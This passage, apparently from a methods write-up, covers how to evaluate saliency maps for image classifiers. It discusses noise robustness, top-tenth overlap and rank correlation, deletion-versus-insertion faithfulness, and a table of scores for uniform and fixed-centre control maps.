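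The noisy copies should have nearly the same classifier scores as the original image, and the study should also record how much the scores of the masked images change. With three seeds and 4,000 masks per map, each method needs 132,000 classifier runs to map one image and its ten noisy copies.

A rank-based measure would complement the relative change. One option is the overlap between the top tenths of two maps, which is easy to interpret because 10 percent is expected by chance. If a superpixel straddles the cut-off, only the share that fits within the top tenth should count. Another option is rank correlation, which covers the whole map. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind such maps.

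The difference between the results of hiding the least important pixels first and hiding the most important pixels first is a better measure of faithfulness than either result alone. Pihlgren and Främling note that the separate tests rank explanations inconsistently when the fill used for hidden pixels changes. At least one fill in the test should differ from the one used to make the map.

Two control maps show which scores are possible without running the classifier. The fixed-centre map in the table marks the central tenth of every image.

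| Measure | Uniform map | Fixed-centre map |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gini index after subtracting the minimum | Undefined | 0.90 |
| Relative change | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation between original and copy | Undefined | 1 |
| Overlap of the top tenth | Depends on the rule for ties | 100 percent |
| Faithfulness difference | About 0 with random order for ties | Often positive, since many photographs show the object in the centre |

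A method that scores similarly to the fixed-centre map on sparseness and robustness is useful only if it is clearly more faithful, including on images where the object is off-centre.
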